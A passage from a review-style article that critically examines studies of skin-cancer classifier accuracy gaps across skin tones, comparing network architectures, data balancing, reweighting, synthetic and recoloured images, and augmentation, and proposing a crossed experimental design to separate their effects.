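They also tested a change to the loss function. A second program recoloured each training photograph to show a different skin type, and the loss function penalised the classifier if its internal description of the image changed. They measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across the six skin types, divided by the average accuracy. This ratio fell in all six backbones, from 0.50 to 0.41 in ResNet-50, for instance. But the absolute difference in true positive rate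 between lighter and darker skin rose in four of the six, so whether the gap narrowed in those four depends on the measure.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, tried five backbones but reported results by skin type only for ResNeXt-101, which they chose because it seemed to perform best overall. They trained it on tumour photographs of skin types I and II. Its AUC-ROC was 0.872 on types III and IV and 0.835 on types V and VI, a gap of 0.037.

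They then added a second classifier that tried to identify skin type from the network's internal features, and trained the network to make skin type harder to identify. The most effective version reduced the gap to 0.030. But across the six variants in their full results, the gap ranged from 0.028 to 0.041, so some variants made it slightly larger. Without repeated training runs, differences this small could be due to chance.

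### Ten backbones with very different gaps

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Larger The Fairer?*, found much larger differences. They trained ten standard network architectures to distinguish between melanoma, moles, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and dermatofibroma. They trained each from scratch with the same settings, so ImageNet pretraining cannot explain the gaps.

They later retrained five of the ten after increasing the number of darker-skin training images fivefold with a data-balancing method. The last column shows the gap after retraining.

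| Backbone | Weights (millions) | Accuracy, lighter / darker | Gap | Gap with more darker-skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 84.0% / 65.4% | 18.6 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 83.3% / 61.7% | 21.6 | not tested |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 | 81.3% / 58.0% | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 83.2% / 59.3% | 24.0 | not tested |
| ProxylessNAS (G) | 5.4 | 83.5% / 56.8% | 26.7 | not tested |
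| MnasNet 1.0 | 3.1 | 81.0% / 51.9% | 29.1 | 15.9 |
| ProxylessNAS (M) | 2.8 | 81.6% / 50.6% | 30.9 | 14.7 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.5 | 80.7% / 48.2% | 32.5 | 19.2 |
| MnasNet 0.5 | 0.9 | 78.5% / 33.3% | 45.2 | 18.2 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 4.2 | 80.0% / 34.6% | 45.4 | not tested |

Across the networks, accuracy varied by less than 6 percentage points on lighter skin and by 32 on darker skin. Overall accuracy hides this difference because, judging by the published figures, only about 1% of the test images showed darker skin. MnasNet 0.5 misclassified two-thirds of the darker-skin images and still had an overall accuracy of 78%. Developers who choose a network by overall accuracy, as many do, could easily pick one that performs badly on darker skin.

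The darker-skin accuracies are all multiples of 1/81, which suggests about 81 test images. ResNet-50 classified 53 of them correctly and MnasNet 0.5 classified 27, a difference too large to be chance. But the three ResNets and MobileNetV2 classified between 47 and 53 correctly, so their ranking may be due to chance. For each network, the researchers reported the fairest version that met an accuracy target, or the most accurate version if none did, instead of an average over repeated runs.

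A more serious problem is that the lighter-skin images are dermoscopic images from ISIC's 2019 collection, while the darker-skin images came from two online atlases that mostly contain ordinary photographs. A network that does badly on the darker-skin images may do so because of the type of image instead of the skin tone. The comparison still shows that backbones differ in how well they handle a small, unusual group of images, but it can't show that skin tone makes the group difficult.

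The researchers suggest that larger networks are generally fairer. Their table supports this only loosely, since MobileNetV3-Large had a bigger gap than MobileNetV3-Small, and ResNet-34 had a bigger gap than ResNet-18.

### How much depends on the backbone and how much on the images

Sheng and colleagues trained five backbones on both sets of images, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of training images and network choice. Adding darker-skin images reduced the average gap from 32 points to 17, and the range across backbones narrowed from 23 to 45 points to 15 to 19 points. The remaining differences between backbones could be chance, because 4 or 5 points corresponds to about four of the 81 test images.

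In an analysis of variance, the training images account for about 69% of the variation among these ten gaps and the backbone for 20%. The other 11% reflects chance and differences in how much the extra images helped each backbone. These shares apply only to this experiment. A smaller change to the training images, or a more varied set of backbones, would have increased the backbone's share.

To motivate their study, the researchers argue that the choice of network can matter more than balancing the data. They compare MnasNet 0.5 trained with the extra images, which has a gap of 22.8 points, with ResNet-18 trained without them, which has a gap of 18.2. Their later tables give 18.2 for MnasNet 0.5 and 21.6 for ResNet-18, which would reverse the comparison. The results as a whole fit a different explanation, in which a shortage of darker-skin images causes much of the gap and the choice of network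 affects how much harm the shortage does.

### Searching for a fairer network

Architecture search is a way for a program to design networks automatically. Sheng and colleagues used it to look for networks that are accurate, fast and fair. In each of 500 rounds, a controller program chose the type and size of a network's building blocks. If the resulting network was fast enough, the program trained and tested it. The controller then received this reward and adjusted its next choices:

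reward = accuracy − gap

A network that was too slow or too inaccurate received −1. To save time, the researchers kept the early layers fixed. In MobileNetV2, the internal features for lighter and darker skin were similar up to about the twelfth layer and diverged after that.

The best small network had a gap of 19.7 points, compared with 23.3 for MobileNetV2, and used a fifth as many weights. The best larger network had a gap of 17.6, compared with 18.6 for ResNet-50. On 81 test images, these differences amount to three more correct answers on darker skin for the small network and one more for the larger one. The search clearly produced smaller networks without making them less fair, but there is little evidence that they were fairer than the best standard ones.

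*Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same team, reported a bigger improvement. The team searched for a network and a mix of training images together, and gave errors on the smaller group more weight. When they set the reward to favour fairness, the average gap over five trained versions was 7.8 points, compared with 22.6 for MobileNetV2 with the same data processing and training method. Accuracy was 12.5 points higher on darker skin and 2.3 points lower on lighter skin. The team chose the five versions with the highest rewards, so the results probably understate how much performance varies from run to run. The images came from the same kinds of sources as in 2022, so the gap again combines the effects of skin tone and image type.

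Sheng and colleagues also tried to separate the three influences:

| Network and changes | Overall accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, unchanged | 81.1% | 23.3 |
| MobileNetV2 with new training method | 81.3% | 21.1 |
| MobileNetV2 with new training method and data | 82.1% | 15.3 |
| Network search alone | 84.1% | 17.6 |
| All three, with the reward favouring accuracy | 84.2% | 15.1 |

Network search alone reduced the gap by about 6 points. Once the data and training method had changed, adding the search raised accuracy by 2 points but barely changed the gap. The accuracy and gap in the third row are exactly the same as those the 2022 paper reports for MobileNetV2 with data balancing alone, so it isn't clear how much the new training method contributed.

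A network can also be fairer in one respect and less fair in another. Sheng, Yang and colleagues (*Muffin*, 2023) trained several networks on the ISIC 2019 images and compared their accuracy across patient ages and lesion sites on the body. ResNet-18 had the smallest differences by age and DenseNet-121 the smallest by body site. When they adjusted the training data or loss function to reduce one kind of difference, the other often grew.

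Their solution was to combine existing networks by adding a small network that takes the outputs of two or more classifiers and learns which to rely on when they disagree. This can help because the classifiers don't make all the same mistakes. In one comparison of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, exactly one of the two was right for 16% of the images.

Sheng and colleagues tested this system by skin tone only on the Fitzpatrick17k dataset. It was more accurate than ResNet-18 on white and medium skin and less accurate on black skin, but its fairness score was better. That score measures only how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, so a network can improve its score by becoming less accurate on the group with the highest accuracy.

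### Evidence from faces and from patients' sex

The largest experiment on network design and fairness concerns face recognition. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, trained 29 network designs in 355 runs on two collections of celebrity photographs, with equal numbers of men and women. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network ranked as a closer match than a picture of the same person. The gap was the difference between the average counts for men and women.

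The gap varied between designs and was only weakly related to accuracy. Among reasonably accurate networks, the correlation between error and gap was 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. The researchers then searched 729 variants of one of the best designs, together with different training settings. On the larger collection, the network they found had a gap of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the original design and 0.38 for Swin, a vision transformer. Vision transformers compare patches of an image with one another and rely much less on convolution.

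Dooley and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that bias is "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". They changed the loss function, optimizer and learning rate as well as the architecture, and some architectures gave very different results when training started from different random weights. Equal numbers of men and women also don't guarantee equally difficult photographs. The researchers cite earlier work that found similar gaps in untrained networks with random weights. The test photographs could explain those gaps, though training images cannot.

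One of their results shows that the effect of a change to the data can depend heavily on the network. They took three closely related networks and randomly changed some training labels in the group with better accuracy, a known method for reducing gaps. The gap fell from 2.18 to 0.03 in one network but more than doubled in the other two. If they had tested only one network, their conclusion about the method could have depended on which one they chose.

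In *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025) compared a ResNet-50 classifier with logistic regression on smartphone photographs of skin lesions from Brazil. The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, used ten hand-designed measurements of a lesion's shape and colour.

| | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 accuracy | 65.0% | 68.7% | 0.0006 |
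| ResNet-50 AUC-ROC | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.007 |
| Logistic regression accuracy | 68.2% | 68.4% | 0.904 |
| Logistic regression AUC-ROC | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.219 |

Varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% had no significant effect on either classifier's performance for women or men. On its face, the study suggests that the type of classifier mattered and the make-up of the training data did not.

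But the evidence is weaker than the low p-values make it look. The researchers tested ResNet-50 on only two groups of 104 patients, half of them women, so a gap of 3.7 points is about four patients, which chance could easily produce. The p-values are so low because the researchers trained the network 50 times and treated the results as separate evidence, although they came from the same patients. They also tested logistic regression on more patients, from five groups instead of two. The study compares men and women, so it can't show how either classifier would perform across skin tones.

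### A language model with skin-tone experts

Some newer skin diagnosis systems build on large language models that can also process images. In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), Shen, Chen and colleagues added eight small "expert" networks to such a model. A gate activates two of them at a time, based on the image and an estimate of the patient's skin tone.

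On 3,333 photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, SkinGPT-R1's diagnostic accuracy was 55.0% for skin type V and 54.9% for type VI. MedGemma 1.5, a general medical model, scored 30.9% and 28.1%. SkinGPT-R1 was least accurate on type I, at 41.4%, a pattern similar to that of the six backbones Pakzad and colleagues trained on the same collection.

The comparison with MedGemma cannot show whether the expert networks were responsible, because the training data also differed. Shen and colleagues had included 8,220 images from a collection of skin diseases on black skin. Their test of the model without its expert networks is more informative. Accuracy fell most on types V and VI, which suggests that the expert networks help on darker skin. But removing them also makes the model smaller, so a fairer test would have replaced them with an ordinary module of the same size.

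On DDI, SkinGPT-R1's accuracy for its worst-performing skin-tone group was 7.1%, compared with 1.4% for LLaVA-Med, another medical model. Even the higher figure is far too low to be useful in a clinic.

### Whether bias is only a data problem

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2021 that developers should not treat bias as only a data problem. Choices such as how long to train a network or whether to compress it can affect rare examples far more than common ones. Changing these choices is also easier than collecting complete, well-labelled data for every group.

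Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei call imbalance and bias in the data the "root cause" and warn that technical fixes could distract from it. On this view, network design matters mainly because the data are uneven. The 2022 comparison of backbones partly supports this, since the differences between backbones nearly vanished once the training set had more darker-skin images. Yet gaps of 15 to 19 points between skin tones remained, and it is unclear whether these came from the data that were still missing, the different image sources or something common to all the networks.

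The two positions also lead to different practical advice. A hospital choosing a classifier today cannot wait for a better training set, and the results for MnasNet 0.5 and ResNet-50 suggest that its choice of network could matter a great deal. A developer with a research budget has more reason to start by improving the training images.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to use a crossed design, training each of several networks on each of several training sets. For example, they could train a plain convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer and a simple model based on hand-designed measurements, each on three sets in which 5%, 25% and 50% of the images show darker skin. The sets should have the same size, the same diagnoses in each skin-tone group and the same image sources, so that only the share of darker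 skin changes.

Training also involves chance, because networks start with random weights and see the images in random order. Researchers should therefore repeat each combination, perhaps five times, which would mean training 60 classifiers. They would need to set every threshold by the same rule on separate images, and report recall, specificity and prevalence-adjusted precision for each group. The pattern of gaps would then point to a cause:

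| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gap changes with the training set but is similar in every design | Training images |
| The gap differs between designs but hardly changes with the training set | Network design |
| More darker-skin images help some designs much more than others | Data and design together |
| The gap is similar in all combinations | The test images, or something else that all the networks share |

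The test groups should have the same diagnoses in the same proportions, confirmed by biopsy and photographed with the same equipment. Otherwise, a difference in disease mix could produce a gap in every network that looks like an effect of skin tone. A gap inherited from ImageNet pretraining would also appear in every network that started with those weights. Training some of the networks from scratch would show whether pretraining caused the gap.

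Testing every network on the same images adds little evidence that a gap exists, but it makes comparisons between networks more precise, because a photograph that is hard for all of them affects all of their results. If two networks' gaps have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of the difference between them is 2(1 − r) times the variance of either gap. With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.4. If detecting a 10-point recall gap in one network takes about 200 cancers per group, detecting a 10-point difference between two networks' recall gaps would therefore take about 80.

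Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Dooley and colleagues trained networks 355 times for their first experiment alone. Finding enough patients would be harder. Even DDI, which drew on ten years of hospital records, included only 48 cancers on skin types V and VI.

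## What happens to the gap when the training data change

If a shortage of darker-skin images causes the gap, adding such images should narrow it. The direct test is to train one network design on two different sets of images and test both versions on the same patients. The design, the test images and their cancer prevalence stay fixed, so they can't cause a change in the gap. In Bogotá, Morales-Forero and colleagues instead changed the network and kept the data the same.

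The test works only if little else in the training set changes. Adding 1,000 images of darker skin also makes the set larger, and often brings in new diseases, cameras and clinics. Researchers also need to report results for both groups, because a gap can close when a network gets worse on lighter skin. The fine-tuning experiment at Stanford closed the gap in AUC-ROC, but it did not separate the effect of skin tone from that of disease mix. Other researchers have selected, balanced, generated or reweighted training images. Few report recall or precision for each skin tone, though in two cases these can be calculated from the published figures.

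### Training on some skin types and testing on the others

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) introduced the Fitzpatrick17k collection and trained VGG-16 networks to recognise its 114 skin conditions. They trained three of the networks on only two neighbouring skin types each. All started with ImageNet weights, and training changed only the last layers, which hold about 1 million of the 135 million weights. The table shows how often each network identified the right condition on the skin types left out of its training. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

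| Trained on | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Types III–IV | 6,089 | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Types V–VI | 2,168 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |

Each network did best on the skin types closest to those it had trained on. The size of the training set does not explain this. On type V, the network trained on types III and IV was right twice as often as the one trained on types I and II, although it had about a fifth fewer training images.

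Selecting training images by skin type also changes the mix of diseases. In Fitzpatrick17k, 25 of the 114 conditions have no type VI images. The average skin type per condition ranges from 1.8 for one form of basal cell carcinoma to 4.3 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a scaly rash. A network trained on types I and II therefore gets few examples of the conditions common on types V and VI, and it would do badly on those types even if skin colour made no difference.

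Groh and colleagues also trained a network on a random selection of images from all skin types. The collection has 3.6 times as many images of types I and II as of types V and VI, yet accuracy was 16% on type I, 17% on type II, 29% on type V and 16% on type VI. A skin type with a small share of the training images does not always have low accuracy. Nearly three-quarters of the images show conditions that are not tumours, so these figures do not measure how many cancers a network would miss.

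### Equal numbers of lighter and darker images

*Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* (Pope, Hassanuzzaman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether balancing the training set removes the gap. It used the 3,623 dermoscopic images in the ISIC Archive that had both a diagnosis and a Fitzpatrick type. None showed type V or VI skin, so "lighter" means types I and II, and "darker" means types III and IV. Five-sixths of the images showed lighter skin.

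The researchers designed a small convolutional network and trained it on about two-thirds of these images. They then discarded benign and lighter-skin images until about 500 remained, half of them showing darker skin, and trained the same design again on this smaller set. The results below come from their published counts and list lighter skin first.

| | Imbalanced set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
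| Cancers caught | 157 of 240 / 15 of 27 | 32 of 44 / 14 of 24 |
| Recall | 65% / 56% | 73% / 58% |
| Specificity | 86% / 91% | 69% / 76% |
| Precision | 64% / 50% | 76% / 52% |
| Precision at the lighter group's prevalence | 64% / 69% | 76% / 77% |

The precision gap disappears in both versions once cancer prevalence is equal across skin tones. The recall gap grew from 10 points to 14 after balancing, but neither gap is statistically significant (z = 1.0 and 1.2), with only 27 and 24 cancers on darker skin. In both versions, recall was lower and specificity higher on darker skin, which would happen if the network gave lesions on darker skin lower scores.

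Pope and colleagues concluded that the network was biased with or without balancing, and that imbalance was therefore not the cause. They based this on "disparate impact", the share of darker-skin lesions flagged divided by the share of lighter-skin lesions flagged. A common rule treats any value below 0.8 as a sign of bias. The imbalanced version scored 0.58. Pope and colleagues report 0.68 for the balanced version, but the counts in their table give 0.62.

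This measure is a poor choice for a disease whose prevalence differs between groups. In the imbalanced test set, 14% of darker-skin lesions and 27% of lighter-skin lesions were malignant. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those lesions and score 0.53, which is worse than the network's score.

The experiment is also a weak test of the training-data explanation. Balancing by discarding images gave the network no new cancers on darker skin to learn from, and it cut the number of darker-skin training images from 415 to fewer than 200. The whole training set shrank even more, and the test images changed too. One would expect the gap to remain if the network needs more examples of darker skin, not just a larger share of them.

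*Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (Aggarwal, 2021) tested whether training on equal numbers of photographs of lighter and darker skin would close the gap. Aggarwal trained one Inception-v3 network on 150 photographs of skin types I to III and another on 150 photographs of types IV and V. Each set was half melanoma and half basal cell carcinoma, and the task was to tell the two apart. Each network then classified 30 new photographs of the skin types it had trained on.

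For melanoma, recall was 60% on lighter skin (9 of 15 melanomas) and 53% on darker skin (8 of 15), a difference of one photograph. Precision was 56% and 50%. The networks classified 17 of 30 photographs correctly on lighter skin and 15 of 30 on darker skin, and random guessing would average 15. Because both results are close to chance, the comparison is weak evidence for Aggarwal's conclusion that developers would need more images of darker skin than of lighter skin to reach equal performance. The conclusion is still plausible, because a disease that looks more varied or stands out less takes more examples to learn.

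### Images from generative models

Collecting photographs of rare cancers on darker skin takes years, so several teams have tried to generate synthetic images with diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images and have a network predict the noise. The training error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and added noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a text description, such as the name of a disease and a skin tone.

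Sagers, Groh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, used OpenAI's DALL·E 2 to create variations of eight real photographs of a disease on the darkest skin, and kept the 32 that looked most realistic and medically plausible. They trained a VGG-16 to tell seven conditions apart using only images of skin types I and II, then added the real photographs of the darkest skin, and then the synthetic images as well. The table shows recall for three conditions on types V and VI.

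| Condition (test images) | Lighter skin only | With 8 real darker images | With 32 synthetic images too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinoma (55) | 54.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses (37) | 24.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| Psoriasis (77) | 75.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The eight real photographs produced most of the improvement. Across all three conditions, the synthetic images added seven correct answers out of 169. Sagers and colleagues could not rule out that DALL·E 2's training data included some of the test photographs.

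Adding images of one disease can raise recall for that disease but lower it for another. In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained on types V and VI and added images of squamous cell carcinoma on light skin. Recall for that cancer on types I and II rose from 27% to 58%, or about 83 more images identified correctly. But recall for basal cell carcinoma on the same skin types fell from 66% to 31%, or about 86 fewer. The added images were the only ones of light skin in the training set, so the network may have learned that light skin meant squamous cell carcinoma. Something similar may have happened when the researchers added dark-skin images of neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases. Recall for squamous cell carcinoma on types V and VI dropped from 56% to 43%. Images added for a rare group should therefore cover all the diagnoses.

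Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, avoided this problem by generating images that kept each condition's original proportion but represented the groups equally. They trained their diffusion model partly on images without diagnoses, which are easier to get. Dermatologists diagnosed the synthetic skin images about as accurately as real ones. In one experiment, the classifier's training set had at most 100 images from the under-represented group. Adding synthetic images raised recall for three skin cancers by 27% on patients similar to those in the training set and by 64% on Australian patients whose labelled images the classifier had not seen. The under-represented group was one sex, so the experiment shows that the method can help a scarce group, but not that it works for skin tone.

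### DermDiff and a recall gap that stayed open

In *DermDiff*, Munia and Imran (2025) applied the idea to skin tone on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, on the benign and malignant tumours in Fitzpatrick17k and generated 60,000 images, with 10,000 benign and 10,000 malignant for each of three skin-tone groups. They trained a ResNeXt-101 classifier with and without these images and tested it on DDI, the Stanford photographs.

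The published results are accuracy, F1 and AUC-ROC. Because the number of cancers in each DDI group is known, accuracy and F1 can be used to estimate how many cancers the classifier detected. The estimates below assume that F1 is the average of the F1 scores for benign and malignant lesions, and they could be off by up to three cancers because of rounding.

| | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
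| AUC-ROC, real images only | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| AUC-ROC, with synthetic images | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Cancers caught, real images only | about 33 of 49 | about 20 of 48 |
| Cancers caught, with synthetic images | about 26 of 49 | about 11 of 48 |
| Precision, real images only | about 35% | about 24% |
| Precision, with synthetic images | about 41% | about 27% |

AUC-ROC rose more on darker skin, which narrowed the gap between skin tones from 0.19 to 0.14. But the darker-skin group had only 48 cancers, so each of its AUC-ROC figures has a standard error of about 0.05, and the rise of 0.07 could be chance. Recall fell in both groups, roughly halving on the darkest skin from about 42% to 23%, and the recall gap did not close. Since AUC-ROC did not fall, recall probably dropped because the new classifier gave lesions lower scores while the threshold stayed the same. A lower threshold might catch the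 missed cancers.

Munia and Imran report that the synthetic images improved several fairness measures for darker skin, including one based on recall, but they give no figures. The reported improvement is hard to reconcile with these counts.

A third version, trained only on ISIC images, had almost no accuracy gap because it detected almost no cancers on any skin tone. It scored 76% on both the lightest and the darkest skin, the best result on darker skin, but its F1 values match those of a program that calls nearly every lesion benign. Accuracy alone can therefore hide a classifier's failure to detect cancer.

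The researchers also tested the classifier on images from a dermoscopy atlas. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised AUC-ROC from 0.61 to 0.68 on the darkest skin and lowered it from 0.71 to 0.69 on the lightest. But the atlas has no skin-tone labels, so a second network assigned them, and the best versions of that network recognised only 40% to 57% of the darkest-skin images in DDI.

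A classifier can learn only a limited amount from generated images. By the published percentages, Fitzpatrick17k has about 208 malignant images of skin types V and VI, from which DermDiff generated 10,000. Stable Diffusion had learned what dark skin looks like in general from hundreds of millions of web pictures, but it had to learn what a melanoma looks like on dark skin mostly from the same few examples that were already available to the classifier.

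### The February 2026 study

In a February 2026 study, Shabu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the 1,407 dark-skin images they had counted among 17,728 from ISIC. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They then generated 808 images and added them to the real ones. With an EfficientNet-B0 classifier, precision rose from 82% to 89%, recall from 78% to 87% and accuracy from 85.5% to 92.1%, but AUC-ROC fell from 0.977 to 0.948.

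The researchers did not split these results by skin tone, so none of the figures measures a skin-tone gap. The figures also do not measure cancer detection, because the classifier separated pigment-cell lesions, including both melanomas and harmless moles, from everything else. A basal cell carcinoma therefore counted as negative.

The improvement also can't have come only from darker-skin images. Even if the original classifier had been right on just half of them and the new one on all of them, real and synthetic, overall accuracy would have reached only about 90%. The rest of the gain must have come from lighter-skin images or from differences between the two runs, since the researchers trained each version once and tested them on different images. They describe the classification result as a feasibility check and note that no dermatologist reviewed the images.

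The better evidence concerns segmentation, the task of outlining a lesion. On real images only, the overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so the synthetic images probably contained some useful information about lesion shape, though this result was not split by skin tone either.

### Darkening existing images

A cheaper method is to recolour the lighter-skin images that developers already have. Morales-Forero and colleagues decided against this because a darkened picture still shows a light-skinned patient's disease, only in a different colour. Recolouring also can't supply cancers that are missing from the original images, such as melanoma on the sole of the foot.

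Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, shows how far a darkened image can be from a real one. Kabir trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, on HAM10000. The program then blended a fixed brown into each picture. For dark skin the blend was 80%:

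new colour = 0.2 × original colour + 0.8 × brown

The brown is the same everywhere, so this shrinks every colour difference to a fifth, including the difference between the lesion and the skin around it. Kabir also describes assigning diagnoses to the finished images in the same proportions as in HAM10000. The generator's only listed inputs are random noise and a skin tone, so a picture labelled melanoma may not look like one.

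Adding 10,000 of these images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on seven diagnoses from 17.7% to 24.9%. Both figures are far below the 67% that a classifier would score on HAM10000 by always answering "mole". Kabir gives no results by skin tone and acknowledges that the images may not show how lesions look on real medium or dark skin.

More careful recolouring can keep lesions recognisable to doctors. Rezk and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Bias in Dermatological Datasets* (Ruga, Zumpano and colleagues, 2025), used style transfer to put lesions from existing photographs onto darker skin. Eight dermatologists diagnosed 75% of those images correctly, compared with 76% of real ones. This doesn't show that the lesions look the way the same diseases do in patients with dark skin, because most of the lesions came from lighter-skinned patients.

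Colour-invariant training, which Pakzad and colleagues used in *CIRCLe*, relies on recoloured images too and is open to the same objection.

### Giving scarce skin tones more weight

Reweighting makes errors on scarce kinds of images count for more during training, without adding any images. In the usual version, an image's weight is the share of images expected to have its combination of skin type and diagnosis if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. For example, if 5% of 10,000 images show dark skin and 11% show melanoma, the expected number of melanomas on dark skin is 55. If there are only 20, each gets a weight of 55/20, or 2.75.

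Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, argue that six skin types are too coarse for this, and treat skin tone as continuous. Their program works in four steps:

1. It removes the hair and the lesion from each image and computes the ITA of every remaining pixel.
2. It measures how far this spread of values is from the typical spread in the training set.
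3. It estimates how common that distance is among the training images.
4. It multiplies the image's training error by a weight that runs from 1 for the rarest distance to 0 for the most common.

One study fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer on HAM10000, which covers seven diagnoses. It reports accuracy for each skin type under the usual reweighting by skin type, and these results can be combined into two groups.

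| | Types I–III (1,908 images), before / after | Types IV–VI (72 images), before / after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.1% / 85.7% | 63 / 63 correct |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.4% / 85.2% | 66 / 64 correct |
| Vision transformer | 85.6% / 84.9% | 66 / 67 correct |

Before any reweighting, all three networks were already slightly more accurate on the darker group, at 88% to 92%, so there was no accuracy deficit on darker skin to close. The researchers point to low accuracy on type VI, which rose from 25% to 75% in the ResNet-50, but that group had four test images, so the number classified correctly rose from one to three. In the MobileNetV2, that number fell from two to one. As in the study by Kinyanjui and colleagues, accuracy on HAM10000 is a poor guide to how many melanomas a network detects.

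To evaluate their own method, Paxton and colleagues mainly report correlations between a network's accuracy on a skin tone and the number of training images with a similar tone. A correlation near zero would mean that accuracy no longer differs for scarce tones. They measured the distance between tones in eleven ways, and the correlation weakened with seven of them in the ResNet-50, two in the MobileNetV2 and five in the vision transformer. The total, 14 of 33 comparisons, is about what one would expect if the method had no consistent effect.

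They also found that accuracy fell among the lightest images as ITA rose from 60° to 120°, by about 20% in the ResNet-50, and took this as a sign that the classifiers also do worse on rare light tones. However, an ITA above 90° means that the skin looks slightly blue in the image, which is more likely to come from lighting or image processing than from very pale skin. The drop is therefore not good evidence that a skin tone's rarity in the training data affects accuracy more than its darkness.

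### Flips, rotations and brightness changes

Almost all developers use ordinary augmentation, which shows the network slightly altered copies of its training images. In *Fairness Evaluation Using Augmented ResNet Models*, George (2025) tested whether this alone could improve results on darker skin by training a ResNet-18 on Fitzpatrick17k to identify both the disease and the skin type. The augmentation consisted of random flips, crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees, and some changes in brightness and contrast. Disease accuracy was highest on skin types V and VI, and George suggests augmentation may be the reason.

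The study had no version without augmentation, so it can't show whether augmentation changed the gap. The six backbones that Pakzad and colleagues trained on the same collection had a similar pattern, probably because of the disease mix. George concedes that the causal link is unclear.

Ruga and colleagues tried augmentation on a far smaller set. They searched seven public collections for moles and melanomas on skin types V and VI and found 16 usable images. Their classifier, which combines a ResNet-50 with several simpler models, had reached 92% accuracy on HAM10000. On the 16 images, it caught 6 of the 9 melanomas and cleared 3 of the 7 moles. The researchers then expanded the set to 80 images by rotating, rescaling and brightening the originals. The classifier now caught 5 of 45 melanomas and cleared 34 of 35 moles, so recall fell from 67% to 11%.

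They treat this as a failure of augmentation, but all 80 images were in the test set. They also write that they trained the classifier on the expanded set, but a classifier trained on its own test images would be unlikely to miss 40 of 45 melanomas. More likely, only the test set changed. In that case, the result shows that small changes in angle and brightness can reverse the classifier's classifications of these lesions, but it does not show whether augmented training images help.

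By contrast, they cite a study by Kushimo and colleagues that reported 98% accuracy on darker skin and 99% on white skin. Kushimo and colleagues combined HAM10000 with about 100 photographs of darker skin, including 37 melanomas, and used augmentation to reach 18,374 images. With so few original photographs of darker skin, the way they were split between the training and test sets matters a great deal. If altered copies of one photograph were in both sets, the network was partly tested on lesions it had been trained on.

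### Whether more data closes the gap

Only the balancing study and DermDiff allow a comparison of cancer recall on lighter and darker skin before and after the training data changed. The recall gap grew from 10 to 14 points in one and from about 26 to about 30 in the other. Chance could explain both increases, but neither result suggests that the gap closed. The best evidence that it can close still comes from fine-tuning on Stanford photographs, but that experiment measured AUC-ROC, not recall.

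Real photographs of darker skin seem to help more than new versions of existing ones. The Stanford experiment used real images, and most of the improvement that Sagers and colleagues found came from eight real photographs. Reweighting had no consistent effect, and the benefit of generated images for darker skin is uncertain. As an exception, Sheng and colleagues halved the accuracy gap by balancing their data, though their lighter and darker images came from different kinds of sources.

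The effect on lighter skin varied. Fine-tuning at Stanford improved AUC-ROC on lighter skin as well, and reweighting left accuracy almost unchanged. In the balancing study, specificity on lighter skin fell from 86% to 69%, probably in part because the training set was much smaller. With DermDiff, recall on the lightest skin fell from about 67% to 53% while precision rose. Results on darker skin can improve without getting worse on lighter skin, but a developer who reports only the darker group could easily overlook a decline.

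Closing a gap by adding data would not prove that missing data had caused it. Suppose that cancers are harder to recognise on darker skin, so that a network needs 400 examples to reach the recall it gets from 200 on lighter skin. With 200 of each there would be a gap, and another 200 images of cancers on darker skin would close it, even though the gap came from the difficulty of recognising them. Nor does a gap that remains after balancing rule out missing data as the cause, if balancing added no cancers on darker skin.

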